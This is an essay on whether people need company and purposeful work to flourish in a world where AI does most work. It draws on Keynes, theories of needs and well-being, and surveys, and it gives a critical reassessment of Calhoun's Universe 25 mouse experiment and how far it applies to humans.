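# Do people need company and purposeful work to flourish, and what would that mean for a world where AI does most work?

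## What the question asks: needs, flourishing, work and a post-labour world

Whether people need company and useful work to live well is an old question in moral philosophy, and psychologists and economists have since gathered much evidence on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical question too. In a post-labour world, machines would do most of the work people are now paid to do, and many people expect such a world to go badly. The simplest version of this worry is that people who get everything they want from machines will no longer need one another and will have nothing to do that matters. On this view, they will withdraw and lose heart, and their society will decay.

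*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, by the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), is the best-known early statement of this fear. Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high as in his day. If there were no important wars or large growth in population, he thought humanity would by then have solved, or nearly solved, what he called the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence. He expected "technological unemployment" along the way, because inventions would save labour faster than people could find new uses for it, but he thought this maladjustment would be temporary.

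Keynes dreaded what would happen once the economic problem was solved. He argued that evolution had shaped human instincts for getting a living, so success would deprive mankind of its "traditional purpose" and might bring on a general "nervous breakdown". He pointed to the many well-off wives in England and America who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but could find nothing they liked better. He also thought that most people with independent incomes had failed disastrously at filling their time.

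These are Keynes's impressions of his own social world, and he gave no figures to support them. His remark about the rich also supports the fear less than it seems to, because he described the ones who failed as having "no associations or duties or ties". Loneliness and a lack of obligations may have hurt them more than the lack of a wage. He also thought that later generations would handle abundance better than the rich of 1930 had, and that for ages to come "the old Adam" in people would want a little work, which a fifteen-hour week could supply.

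The belief that people need jobs is still widespread. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work, and Ramamurti published the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* (December 2025). Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their interests, but even among them fewer than 30 per cent did. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 per cent of respondents to the same poll said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. For Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), nearly 1,000 voters wrote down what people should do to earn a living and feel a sense of purpose if AI keeps taking on more work. Their most common answer was work that calls for a human presence, such as nursing, teaching or therapy.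 Because the question combined livelihood and purpose, the answers cannot show which of the two people were afraid of losing. Polls of this kind measure only how common the belief is, and whether it is true depends partly on what "need" means.

### Needs and wants

People want many things they do not need, and a small child may need vegetables without wanting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes two senses of "need" that the British philosopher David Wiggins distinguished in his essay "Claims of Need". In the instrumental sense, a person needs something for a further end, which can be any end, as when an arsonist needs a match. In the categorical sense, a person needs whatever they must have to avoid harm.

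The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that every claim of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", so only the Y ever matters. Wiggins replied that avoiding harm is not a further end like Y, because it is already part of what "need" means. In his categorical sense, a need is something whose lack seriously harms a person, whether or not they want it, and the fear of decay concerns needs of this kind. In *To Have a Need*, Colton finds this picture roughly accurate but Wiggins's detailed analysis inadequate, and adds that people also need what reduces danger to them. On that wider view, someone might need friends as protection, even if many friendless people come to no harm.

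Wiggins reserved the term "vital" for needs whose neglect does grave harm, which nobody can do much to alter, and for which there is hardly any substitute. The last condition is the hardest for jobs to meet. A woman who loses her job may suffer badly, but that doesn't show she needs a job if running a choir or a food bank could do for her what the job did. Philosophers make a similar point by distinguishing needs from their satisfiers, the things that meet them. Two people may both need recreation, though one finds it in music and the other only on a mountain. Employment could likewise be a common and effective satisfier that something else could replace.

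Philosophers' lists of needs tend to support this reading. David Braybrooke's list includes companionship and social recognition but not work. However, he compiled it by asking what people need in order to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers, so part of his test would not apply in a world without workers. Len Doyal and Ian Gough list "significant primary relationships" but mention work only to require that it not be hazardous. David Miller allows needs to vary between societies, so literacy is a need wherever a minimally decent life depends on reading. By his reasoning, a job might be a need in a society where people despise the unemployed, and stop being one if their attitudes changed.

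### What makes a life go well

A person might have every need met and still live a poor life. Flourishing is the broader idea of a life going well as a whole, which may include more than feeling good. Philosophers more often use the term "well-being", partly because "flourishing" can suggest that humans have a natural purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes. The claim that "humans need work" means different things under the main theories of well-being.

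For a hedonist, well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Work then matters only through how it makes people feel over a lifetime, so idle people who felt just as good would be missing nothing, and feeling useful would be as good for a person as being useful. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they are only plugged in. Most people who refuse the machine want to have done something, as well as to feel that they have.

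Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On this view, whether people need work depends on whether they want it. But wants depend on what a person has known. A man who has lived in a monastery since childhood may choose to stay because he cannot picture life as a cook or a gardener. He gets what he wants, but he might have been better off outside. The Americans who told pollsters that people need jobs may be in a similar position, since few of them have seen a good life without employment up close. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. John Rawls illustrated a problem with this version by imagining a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass at Harvard, which would make counting grass the best life for her.

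Objective-list theorists say that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. The psychologist Martin Seligman's list includes positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A job can supply all of these, though employment itself is not on the list. Critics find such lists élitist, because they imply that something can benefit a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it.

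Aristotelians explain what belongs on the list by appealing to human nature. They hold that a good life develops and exercises distinctively human powers, above all reason. Some philosophers in this tradition see work as central to this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Approaches to Work and Labor*. Aristotle admired skilled production but also held that a virtuous life requires leisure. His view gives much stronger support to the claim that people need demanding activity than to the claim that they need an employer.

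Researchers who want numbers mostly ask people about themselves. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates three things in its guidelines for national surveys:

- **Daily mood** is how a person feels from hour to hour. Some researchers have people go back over the previous day and rate their feelings in each part of it.
- **Life satisfaction** is a person's considered judgement of how their life is going, often on a scale from 0 to 10.
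- **Sense of purpose** is whether a person finds their life worthwhile or meaningful.

Nearly 90 per cent of OECD member states collect data on life satisfaction, but countries still differ in how they measure the other two.

The three do not always go together. The economist Betsey Stevenson shows in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that life satisfaction rises with income both between and within countries, though each extra dollar adds less. Yet when Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poorer countries were more likely to say yes. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this pattern disappeared once they took religiosity into account. Japan's government has asked people since 2024 about *ikigai*, the sense of having something to live for. Richer people report slightly more of it, but it is much more closely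 tied to volunteering and community life than to income. These are correlations, and people with a strong sense of purpose may simply volunteer more. Still, they give little reason to expect that wealth from AI alone would give people a purpose.

No questionnaire settles which theory of well-being is right. The grass-counter might report a splendid sense of purpose.

### Work, employment and contribution

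Suppose a disabled boy cannot feed himself, and his father gives him lunch on Monday, a paid carer from an agency on Tuesday, and a volunteer from a local charity on Wednesday. All three are working, since work is sustained effort towards a goal outside the activity itself, paid or unpaid. Only the carer's work is employment, which is work done for pay. Each makes a contribution if the boy ends up better off than he would otherwise have been.

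Official statisticians distinguish work from employment in much the same way. In 2013 the International Conference of Labour Statisticians (ICLS) recognised five forms of work and limited the term "employment" to work done for others "in exchange for pay or profit". The father's cooking counts as another form of work, production for his own household's use.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as work. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is Work?*, defines it as activity that produces a benefit external to the person doing it, and rejects effort as a test because a museum receptionist on a quiet day is working with little effort, while a hiker on holiday may be exhausted without working. That objection is fair if the aim is to share out work justly, but effort matters more to the fear of decay, because striving is part of what people are afraid of losing. Tyssedal also shows that work and contributing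 to others don't always go together. Robinson Crusoe works hard on his island only for his own benefit, and a friendly smile does others good without being work.

People can also have jobs that make no meaningful contribution to the world, at least in the public's opinion. In a YouGov poll, 43 per cent of Americans said that all or most US jobs make such a contribution, and 25 per cent said that only some or none do.

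Leisure differs from all of these because its value lies in doing it oneself, so nobody can hire a substitute to sunbathe for them. Most work is valued for its product, so a machine can take it over. Suppose a robot could feed the boy just as well as his father does. The father could still make lunch and hold the spoon, and that would still be work, but he would no longer be contributing anything unless the boy preferred to have him there.

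### Kinds of post-labour world

According to the chapter *The Philosophy of Work*, a good job now produces goods and services and gives people income, sociability and significance. Machines could take over the production, but the effect on people's income, sociability and significance would depend on the kind of world in which this happened. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish several such worlds.

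Jobs might become unnecessary because machines produce so much, and people share it so widely, that nobody has to earn a living, though anyone who wants a job can still find one. Or jobs might become unavailable because machines do nearly everything better or more cheaply than people, and no employer wants to hire a person. People could then be rich or destitute, depending on who owns the machines and whether the state pays everyone an income. Governments might also create jobs or, as Keynes proposed, share the remaining work as widely as possible by shortening hours.

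Uneven job loss, where some people lose their jobs to machines while their neighbours keep theirs, is not strictly speaking a post-labour world. The norm to work, the expectation that an able adult should have a job, still applies to those who cannot meet it. This case is the most like present-day unemployment, and respondents who had such unemployment in mind when pollsters described a world without paid work were not answering the question they were asked.

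None of these worlds has arrived, and most adults still spend a good part of their time working. Chan and colleagues stress that it is highly uncertain how far AI will change that. Some economists and computer scientists expect a modest or gradual effect on the economy, while others forecast a profound transformation.

### The argument in steps

Those who expect decay seldom set out their reasoning in full. They often begin from Universe 25, the enclosure in which the American researcher John Calhoun kept mice supplied with food and water from 1968 to 1973, and go on to human evolution and human needs. Put together, the argument is this:

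1. Plenty without struggle ruins social animals.
2. Human sociality exists for the sake of survival, so it will wither once survival is assured.
3. People need the bodily company of other people.
4. People need to contribute to the lives of others.
5. A post-labour world removes the struggle, the company and the chance to contribute.
6. So a post-labour world would be bad for us.

The claims about company and contribution could be true even if nothing about the mice applies to humans. But the conclusion follows from them only with the fifth step, which depends on whether we mean employment, work or contribution. A post-labour world removes most employment by definition, but it need not remove work, since the father can still make lunch. Whether it removes contribution depends on whether the boy, and people generally, would still be better off for having one another.

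## What happened in Calhoun's mouse enclosure

The first step of the argument, that plenty without struggle ruins social animals, rests mainly on Universe 25, Calhoun's mouse enclosure. Calhoun, an ecologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, spent about four decades watching rats and mice multiply in closed spaces. He was studying crowding, so he gave the animals all the food, water and nesting material they could use so that only space would run short.

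### The earlier rat studies

In 1947 a neighbour in Towson, Maryland, let Calhoun fence off a quarter of an acre of woodland for rats. He put in five pregnant females and calculated that the pen could hold up to 5,000 rats. As Ramsden and Adams recount in *Escaping the Laboratory* (2008), the population levelled off at 150 and never passed 200 in the two years he watched it.

Accounts of Calhoun's work often leave out results like this one. Even the historians Adams and Ramsden (2024), in *Rat City*, write that every version of the experiment between 1947 and 1983 ended in extinction. That cannot be literally true of the Towson rats, or of most of the colonies that followed. According to Melchor's *Universe 25 Experiment*, Ramsden himself says that Calhoun had to stop his earlier crowding experiments for lack of laboratory space, and that Universe 25 was the first he ran to completion.

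Calhoun moved his rats indoors in the 1950s, to pens of ten by fourteen feet. He used 32 rats in one series and 56 in another, let each population grow to about twice the number he thought the space could hold, and observed it for sixteen months (Hammock, 1971, *Behavioral changes due to overpopulation in mice*). Females stopped building proper nests and dropped their young while carrying them. Some males attacked females and juveniles, while others withdrew and ate and drank only when the rest were asleep. In the worst parts of the pens, as many as 96 per cent of infants died. Calhoun described these results in a 1962 *Scientific American* article that made him famous.

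The phrase "behavioral sink" comes from these rats. Calhoun used it to describe how rats that kept meeting others at a food hopper came to associate eating with company, and then crowded into one place to eat even when there was food elsewhere. Many writers use it more broadly, for the collapse of a whole rodent society. Hard pellets behind wire mesh encouraged the crowding, because the rats had to stand side by side for a long time to gnaw them. The critical essay *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* points out that not all of Calhoun's crowded populations developed a sink, and Calhoun attributed the difference to the type of food.

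The feed's vitamin A content may also have caused some of the bad mothering that shocked readers in 1962. Calhoun learned only later that makers of laboratory feed had raised it to four times the normal level. In his lecture *From Mice to Men* (1973), he described repeating the rat studies with two synthetic diets that differed only in vitamin A. Under severe crowding, mothers on the normal diet reared 54 per cent of their young to weaning, while mothers on the enriched diet reared 24 per cent. Both groups were crowded, so crowding could not account for the gap.

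### Universe 25

Calhoun's paper *Death Squared* (1973) is the main published record of the mouse enclosure. In July 1968 he put four pairs of BALB/c mice, a common inbred strain of white laboratory mouse, into a pen 101 inches (about 2.6 metres) square, with walls too high for them to escape. Mesh tunnels ran up the walls to 256 nest boxes, each with room for fifteen mice. Food and water never ran out, no predator could get in, and the founders came from a healthy breeding colony. Calhoun had removed most causes of death other than old age. He had also prevented emigration; in the wild, many young mice leave the place where they grew up.

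| Day | Date | State of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | July 1968 | Eight mice enter the pen |
| 104 | October 1968 | First litters; numbers then double every 55 days |
| 315 | May 1969 | 620 mice; doubling now takes 145 days |
| 560 | January 1970 | Peak of 2,200 mice |
| 600 | March 1970 | Last birth of a pup that survives |
| About 920 | January 1971 | Last conception |
| 1,444 | June 1972 | 122 mice left |
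| 1,588 | November 1972 | 27 mice left |

The population stopped growing well before it filled the nest boxes, which had room for 3,840 mice. Even at the peak, about a fifth of the nest sites were usually empty, and a pregnant female could have found a box to herself. Yet hundreds of mice lay packed together on the open floor in the middle of the pen.

Food was as abundant on day 200, when the colony was thriving, as on day 800, when it was dying, so abundant food alone can't explain the collapse. Food and safety from predators may well have been necessary for it, since hungry or hunted mice would never have reached such numbers, but something else must have changed in between.

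The colony died out "probably sometime in 1973", as Atlas Obscura's *The Doomed Mouse Utopia That Inspired the Rats of NIMH* puts it, and that seems the right degree of precision. Many retellings, including one in Distillations magazine, say it reached zero in the spring of 1973, but this was still a forecast when *Death Squared* appeared that January. Calhoun had extended the recent rate of decline and predicted that the last male would die on 23 May. In the printed text of his lecture, he later confirmed that all the mice had eventually died of old age, with no recovery even after their numbers had fallen, but he gave no date. He delivered the lecture in April 1973 and it came out in October, so he may have added that sentence in between.

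The extinction is better documented than some critics allow. The 1973 paper reports 27 survivors out of 2,200, the youngest over two and a half years old, which is very old for a mouse. *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* mistakenly says the population had only halved by then.

### Calhoun's explanation

Calhoun thought the trouble began with too many healthy young. On day 315 the pen held 150 adults, whose fourteen social groups occupied all the best nesting areas, and 470 younger mice whose mothers had reared them well. In the wild many of these young mice would have died or moved away, but in the pen nearly all of them grew up and none could leave.

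A group of mice has a limited number of social roles. One male holds the territory, a few other males live alongside him, and the females breed inside it. In the enclosure, older mice that would normally have died kept their roles, so most newcomers found none. Young males that failed to force their way in gave up and gathered on the floor in the middle of the pen. The territorial males then left them alone, but they still had wounds and scars because one of them occasionally savaged the others. Females without a role mostly retreated to the higher, less popular nest boxes and were less violent than these males.

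Meanwhile the territorial males grew exhausted from fighting so many challengers and defended less and less ground. This exposed nursing mothers to intruders, so the mothers took over the fighting. They also became aggressive toward their own young. Some maimed or killed their pups within days of birth, and others attacked their pups and drove them out shortly before weaning.

Pups who left home early had formed no strong bond with any adult. When two of them approached each other in the crowd, a third mouse was likely to push between them before they could interact. Calhoun argued that for these reasons the last generations never learned to court, defend a territory or rear young. He and his colleagues called the males among them the "beautiful ones". They ate, drank, slept and groomed, and they had perfect coats because they never fought. Calhoun saw them as survivors of bad mothering who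 had missed the early experience from which a mouse learns to live with others, though Distillations makes them sound spoiled by describing them as "obsessing over their appearance".

The females of that generation fared no better. Calhoun ended a second, parallel population early and autopsied 148 females that were among the last born before its numbers began to fall. Their median age was 334 days, by which time a normal female would have had five or more litters, but only 18 per cent had ever conceived.

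This explanation combines a shortage of roles with an excess of unwanted encounters, and Calhoun never separated the two. He believed that rats, mice and people can cope with only a limited number of meaningful interactions, and he put the best group size for rats or humans at about twelve. On that view, the problem was how often animals were forced to meet. In an essay for the US National Library of Medicine, Adams and Ramsden (2017) stress that he blamed the conflict on poorly divided space, not on density as such. Some of his other experiments support him. Melchor reports that when Calhoun added rooms that let the animals avoid one another, they lived at high density with far less harm. But the extra rooms might also have created more territories, and so more roles.

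Giving the mice more space did little to help them recover, which suggests they had not been reacting only to the crowd around them. Calhoun's colleague Halsey Marsden moved small groups from the declining colony into new pens at very low density, where they almost entirely failed to form a society or to breed. He also gave some of them partners of the opposite sex who had grown up in uncrowded conditions, which helped very little. Calhoun had seen much the same in rats. After one of the vitamin A studies, he spared four males and four females from the most crowded generation. All were in excellent physical condition, but they produced no young after the crowd was gone.

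Marsden's transfers are the best evidence that the damage lasted, but they are weaker evidence of its cause, because a mouse with a harmful mutation or a sterilising infection would still have had it in the new pen. Age may also have contributed. No pup born after day 600 survived, so mice transferred later were older, and a female mouse's fertility drops sharply in her second year.

### How far to trust the result

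According to Melchor, Calhoun called the study "not normal science" and described it as the observation and reconstruction of a process. He had no matching enclosure in which he changed only one thing, such as opening an exit or removing some of the young. Each step in his explanation fits what he saw, but he inferred the steps from the collapse of a single colony, and other explanations might fit as well.

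Calhoun also published very little. The name Universe 25 implies at least 24 earlier universes, and *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* emphasizes how few of them he reported in detail. Some of those populations were stable, he held others at a fixed size, and it is sometimes hard to tell which universe an article describes. Readers therefore cannot tell how often the conditions he describes led to collapse. One extinction would be much less striking among dozens of colonies with mixed results than in a single attempt, although Calhoun's habit of stopping colonies early makes even a count of extinctions hard to interpret.

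The most informative comparison comes from a thesis that A. Kessler completed in 1966, before Universe 25 began. Kessler founded two dense populations with a mixture of four strains of mice, sixteen pairs in all, and kept a third population as a control. The dense populations grew until there was less than three square inches per mouse, while Universe 25 at its peak had between four and five square inches of floor per mouse, plus the space in the nest boxes. Kessler's mice had some of the same problems, including abnormal sexual behaviour, few pregnancies and very high infant mortality, but the adults stayed generally healthy and numbers held steady. When Kessler moved mice to less crowded surroundings, they bred again, the opposite of what Marsden found.

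Kessler watched the populations for a limited time, and a colony that looks stable may still decline later. But the results show that mice can live in a closed pen with unlimited food and extreme crowding without becoming permanently unable to breed. They also count against the version of Calhoun's mechanism based on stress from constant contact. Under that version, interaction should have risen, but Kessler saw the mice withdraw socially and interact less.

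The cause of the difference is uncertain. Kessler suggested the types of mice, the number of founders and the layout of the enclosures. Calhoun favoured the number of founders, but *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* notes that when he varied it in a later series, it seemed to have little effect. The strain and the layout are therefore more likely causes. Chance may also have played a part, since Kessler's two dense populations began in the same way but differed in mortality, behaviour and reproduction.

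Hammock, a master's student in psychology, tried to reproduce Calhoun's findings. The mice in his pilot study became overcrowded and disturbed, but those in his main experiment never overpopulated. He put sixteen Swiss Webster mice into each of two small boxes and sixteen into a much larger one. In just over six months, the mice in the small boxes produced many pups but weaned none. Those in the large box multiplied until they reached what he called its comfortable limits, then also stopped weaning young.

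Hammock then removed some of the adults from one of the small boxes. The remaining mice weaned 41 per cent of their next litter, 30 per cent of the one after that and none of the third. Their failure to raise young was reversible, and it seemed to limit the population. He concluded that mice innately sense how many animals a space can support, and that they exceed that number only when they reach it too suddenly. Three boxes of mice are far too few to establish this. His adults had also grown up in ordinary conditions, so we don't know whether mice reared in a violent crowd could have recovered so easily. Still, his result suggests that infant deaths in a crowded pen can keep a population steady without leading to its extinction.

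Inbreeding probably doesn't explain the collapse, even though all 2,200 mice descended from eight animals. BALB/c mice were already inbred, and breeders maintain such strains by mating brothers with sisters for generation after generation, so a little more inbreeding in the pen should have made little difference. *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* also raises the possibility of mutational meltdown, in which harmful new mutations build up because hardly any animals die young of natural causes. That process takes time, and Adams and Ramsden describe the last survivors as only third- or fourth-generation descendants of the founders. It seems unlikely that enough mutations could have built up so quickly to make nearly every mouse sterile.

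The choice of strain is a more serious worry. BALB/c mice tend to be anxious, and the males aggressive. Calmer mice might have shared the space better. A genetically mixed colony like Kessler's could also adapt. Coat colours shifted in the same direction in both of his dense populations, which suggests that some lines were outbreeding others. The mice in Universe 25 were so alike genetically that natural selection could change almost nothing.

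Calhoun used this uniformity to support his own view. He reasoned that if the mice were nearly identical, their surroundings must have caused the difference between a scarred fighter and one of the beautiful ones. That inference is reasonable, but the surroundings include germs as well as other mice.

When Calhoun presented his results in London, audience members asked about hygiene, and he conceded that his team had not been very sanitary. They cleared out most of the droppings and soiled bedding every six weeks to two months and never sterilised anything, which he thought was unnecessary in a closed system. He pointed out that his mice survived better than those in most laboratory colonies. About a dozen mice ran in continual circles, which he suspected might be a sign of infection. Good adult survival is evidence against a lethal epidemic, but it is much weaker evidence against an infection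 that leaves adults alive and infertile. Calhoun does not seem to have tested for such an infection.

Calhoun could have done much to separate these explanations by fostering newborn pups from the declining colony with healthy mothers in an uncrowded pen. If the pups had grown up to court and breed normally, the cause would have been how the colony raised its young, as he believed. If they had grown up sterile, he would have had reason to suspect their genes or an infection from birth, and an outbreak among their foster families would have pointed to infection. Marsden moved animals too late in their lives to test this. Nobody seems to have tried it with pups while the colony still produced them, and present-day rules on animal research would not permit another Universe 25.

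## Whether the mice tell us anything about people who have plenty

Even if Calhoun was right about why his colony died, the mice would be a warning to people only if a post-labour world shared the feature of the enclosure that ruined the colony, and if people would respond to that feature as the mice did. Writers who invoke Universe 25 seldom say which feature they mean, and over fifty years the popular choice has shifted from overcrowding to having too little to do.

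### How a lesson about crowding became one about idleness

In 1968, the year Universe 25 began, the biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that population growth would cause mass starvation. Calhoun's mice seemed to show, as the magazine Cabinet (2011) puts it, that crowding could destroy a society before famine did. The journalist Tom Wolfe borrowed Calhoun's phrase "behavioral sink" for an essay on New York. In 1971 Senator Robert Packwood drew on Calhoun's work when he urged the US government to consider population growth.

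Distillations' *Mouse Heaven or Mouse Hell?* (2022) describes several other lessons that later readers drew from the mice. Opponents of the welfare state said the mice had lacked healthy challenges. Others blamed the loss of traditional sex roles, and some on the left blamed a few aggressive males for keeping the best nest boxes to themselves.

The critic Ted Gioia applies the story to AI in *Is Silicon Valley Building Universe 25?* He asks what people would do if AI took care of all their needs, and he looks to the mice for an answer. In his account, they faced no competition or threats. He infers that mice need challenges and obstacles, and that people, being more complicated, need them even more. Crowding plays almost no part in his version because the trouble began when the pen was only about a fifth full.

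But the mice did have challenges. As Distillations points out, most of them faced far more competition than they would have in the wild, and the disorder began when young males lost fights and could not escape. Gioia also says the dominant males devoted themselves to preening, which confuses them with the "beautiful ones" of a later generation.

Calhoun gave some support to the idleness reading. He told an interviewer in 1971, "If we try to make everyone totally happy, we'll destroy mankind." According to Ramsden and Adams, he thought that a utopia that met everyone's basic needs and removed hierarchy would neglect other social and psychological needs. But he attributed the collapse to missing roles and unwanted contact, not to comfort.

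### What a post-labour world would share with the enclosure

The most obvious similarity between the mouse colony and a world where AI does most work is abundance, at least if people share what the machines produce. But the colony had the same food and safety while it was thriving as while it was dying. Plenty is also unlikely to have harmed the mice gradually, over generations. Breeders had already kept Calhoun's strain in cages, with regular food and no predators, for many generations, and those mice still courted and reared young.

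Plenty allowed more mice to survive in the pen, and Calhoun based his general claim in *Death Squared* on this. He wrote, in a passage reproduced by the blog post *Mouse Utopia* (2014), that the same results should follow in any mammal that forms social groups once the usual causes of death become much rarer, because too many individuals then survive. Rich countries offer a partial test. Infant deaths fell steeply there in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and populations boomed, but then people had fewer children, in many places too few to replace themselves. When trouble began in Universe 25, there were about three young mice for every adult. A country with small families has no such surplus of young people competing for places in society, whether people or AI do its work.

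Confinement is a poorer match. People with an income and no job to keep them in one place should find it easier to move than they do now. A government could take that freedom away, for instance by paying an income only to those who stayed where it put them, but the harm would then come from that rule, not the plenty. Gioia concedes that people can leave the virtual worlds he compares to the pen, "at least for the time being".

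Nor does automation make a place more crowded. If anything, people who no longer had to live near an employer could spread out.

That leaves the shortage of roles, which a post-labour world might well share. Machines, like the older mice, would then fill many of the roles that the young would otherwise have grown into. Whether people would suffer as the mice did depends on how alike the two species are, and researchers have compared them at length only on crowding.

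### What crowding does to people

Ehrlich encouraged a young psychologist, Jonathan Freedman, to begin the first laboratory studies of human crowding at Stanford in the late 1960s. According to Ramsden's *From Rodent Utopia to Urban Hell*, Freedman gave tasks to groups of high-school and university students in rooms of different sizes, keeping the group size the same, and looked for stress, discomfort, aggression and competitiveness. In his book *Crowding and Behavior* (1975), he reported that density had no appreciable ill effect. Freedman had started out believing that crowding was harmful, and he wrote that it took years of evidence to change his mind, so the result is hard to attribute to wishful thinking.

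Other psychologists did find effects, though these were modest and not all harmful. In *Density does affect task performance*, Paulus reports three experiments with 236 undergraduates, in which larger groups, smaller rooms and closer neighbours each made people perform worse, though the smaller rooms affected only the men. The review in *Close Encounters of the Stressful Kind* suggests that findings differ partly because crowded people generally did worse at complex tasks but not at simple ones, though a few studies found no loss at either. Epstein and a colleague found that crowding put people in a state of arousal, after which men tended to compete while women formed close, cooperative groups.

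But an hour or two in a small room is very unlike a life in a crowded pen. The psychologist Andrew Baum raised this objection at the time and studied college dormitories, where students live at close quarters for months. He compared buildings laid out along corridors with buildings divided into suites, and found evidence that crowding did harm and that architects could reduce the harm by arranging the rooms differently.

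Studies of whole cities cover longer periods but have trouble separating crowding from poverty. The best known, Galle, Gove and McPherson's *Population Density and Pathology* (1972), used records from Chicago and found that having more people per room was associated with higher mortality, more juvenile delinquency, more families on public assistance and more admissions to mental hospitals. Calhoun welcomed this as confirmation of his work with rats. The economist Julian Simon, in *A Greater Population Does Not Damage Health, or Psychological and Social Well-Being*, thought poverty was the most likely explanation, and added that thinly populated slums on the edges of cities often have more of these problems than dense ones. Adjusting for social class can help only if class is measured well. Ward's *Methodological considerations in the study of population density and social pathology* reanalysed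 an earlier overcrowding study, probably the Chicago one, with different measures of class and ethnicity, and several of the results changed significantly.

Hong Kong was a harder test, because people there had on average only about 32 square feet of living space each, little more than a double bed. Robert Edward Mitchell interviewed residents, allowed for the other hardships of bad housing, and distinguished severe strain from superficial strain. He found that high density had very little effect on individuals or families, although strain did rise when two families had to share one home. He thought congestion might still be a significant source of stress.

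The mice failed above all at reproduction, so the nearest human comparison may be *Crowding and human reproduction* (Johnson and Booth, 1976), a study of 470 women in Toronto. Neither a crowded household nor a crowded neighbourhood affected the women's chances of becoming pregnant or their babies' chances of surviving to age one. Toronto was not very crowded by world standards, and the study could not rule out an effect under worse conditions.

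By the 1970s psychologists had begun to use "density" for the number of people in a space and "crowding" for the feeling that there are too many. *The urban animal* (Ramsden, 2009) explains that this feeling depends on how much privacy people want, their control over the situation and their role in it. Prisons could therefore relieve the stress by giving inmates their own cells. This brings the human results closer to Calhoun's own view than to what his popularisers said. He blamed contact that an animal could not avoid, and a thousand families in separate flats in one tower may have very little of that.

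Nobody has studied people who spent several generations in a sealed, crowded space, and such an experiment would be unethical. But the popular lesson about crowding held up poorly, even though crowding was the subject of the experiments. Calhoun never set out to study idleness, so readers who now draw a lesson about it from the same mice have less reason for confidence than those who feared crowding.

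### Young's caution and Calhoun's replies

Calhoun first presented Universe 25 at the Royal Society of Medicine in London. When someone in the audience asked what it might mean for people, the chairman, the anatomist J. Z. Young, said that Calhoun should be very cautious about extrapolating from mice to men. The remark troubled Calhoun because it came from a comparative biologist, and he devoted much of his 1973 lecture in Philadelphia to answering it.

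His main reply was that medical researchers constantly apply what they learn from animals to the human body. He thought that only an old prejudice, which he traced to Descartes, stops them from doing the same with mind and social life. He argued that we should assume a principle found in one species holds for all until someone demonstrates a difference.

One of his own examples weakens his argument. He cited researchers who had tried a combination of three drugs on mice with a disease resembling lupus. They treated their success as a reason to begin controlled trials on human patients, not as proof that the drugs would work in people. By that standard, Universe 25 supplies a hypothesis about human societies, and the evidence for it has to come from humans. There is also some evidence that animals much closer to us than mice respond differently. *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?* mentions research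 on a colony of rhesus monkeys whose behaviour changed with density, but without anything like the collapse Calhoun saw.

Calhoun also denied that only humans live by learned values. He had trained one group of rats to drink only in pairs and another to drink only alone, by locking the water levers whenever they did otherwise. One of the solitary drinkers learned to climb into the paired drinkers' pen. Each time he went to drink, a resident came to stand beside him, as its training required, and he dragged it away and wounded it. The residents never fought back. Half of them died of their wounds, and Calhoun killed the rest because they were so badly hurt. He concluded that they had acquired an altruistic value and a taboo on attacking a companion who was behaving correctly. This result narrows the gap between rats and people, but unlike the rats, people could discuss and change a custom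 that was killing them.

Calhoun was least cautious about the Ik of Uganda, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull had described as cruel even to their own children. Calhoun attributed this to their move from small hunting bands into larger permanent villages, and wrote that the Ik had failed to remain human just as his mice had failed to remain mice. A reviewer, Kleinman, objected that the Ik were hardly crowded on their mountain, and thought they had lost their culture and their sense of worth. If Kleinman is right, the Ik are a better example of the effects of losing a way of life than of the effects of crowding.

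Calhoun did not expect people to copy the mice exactly, and he predicted that crowding would raise human birth rates. In mice, he said, crowding destroys the most complex behaviour, which is courting, mating and defending territory, so they stop breeding. He thought the most complex human behaviour was creating and using ideas, so crowded people would lose the ability to grasp the ecological and economic reasons for having small families, and would have more children. He cited the Chicago study, which had found higher fertility in crowded conditions. Gioia and others now point to falling birth rates as a sign that people are becoming like the mice, which is the opposite of what Calhoun predicted. The analogy rules out little if both more births and fewer births can count as a match.

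Calhoun's most interesting idea about people was "conceptual space", the network of ideas and technologies that people build as physical space runs short. Ramsden and Adams describe his theory that as a population grows, people divide their labour more finely and invent new social roles. This lets each person go on dealing with a limited number of others, as human biology requires, even in a city of millions. Calhoun therefore disagreed with Ehrlich's view that every additional person makes things worse, and he opposed laws to limit family size. But he thought conceptual space had a limit, and he feared that a population held at a fixed size would stagnate, with each vacant role going to someone just like its last holder.

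Calhoun even saw a hint of such inventiveness in rats. In one of his outdoor pens, a group of low-ranking rats packed the loose earth from their burrows into a ball and rolled it out, whereas other rats carried it out bit by bit. Calhoun compared this to the invention of the wheel. But the rats had only found a better way to dig. Neither they nor the mice in Universe 25 created new roles in their societies. If people can create roles when there are too few, then by Calhoun's own account they differ from mice in the way that matters most to the argument.

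Many of the roles people invented in the past were jobs, and AI might take over new jobs as fast as people invent them. But a role doesn't have to be a job. For example, a village football league needs referees, and the players may want a neighbour to referee even if a machine could do it better.

### What survives of the analogy

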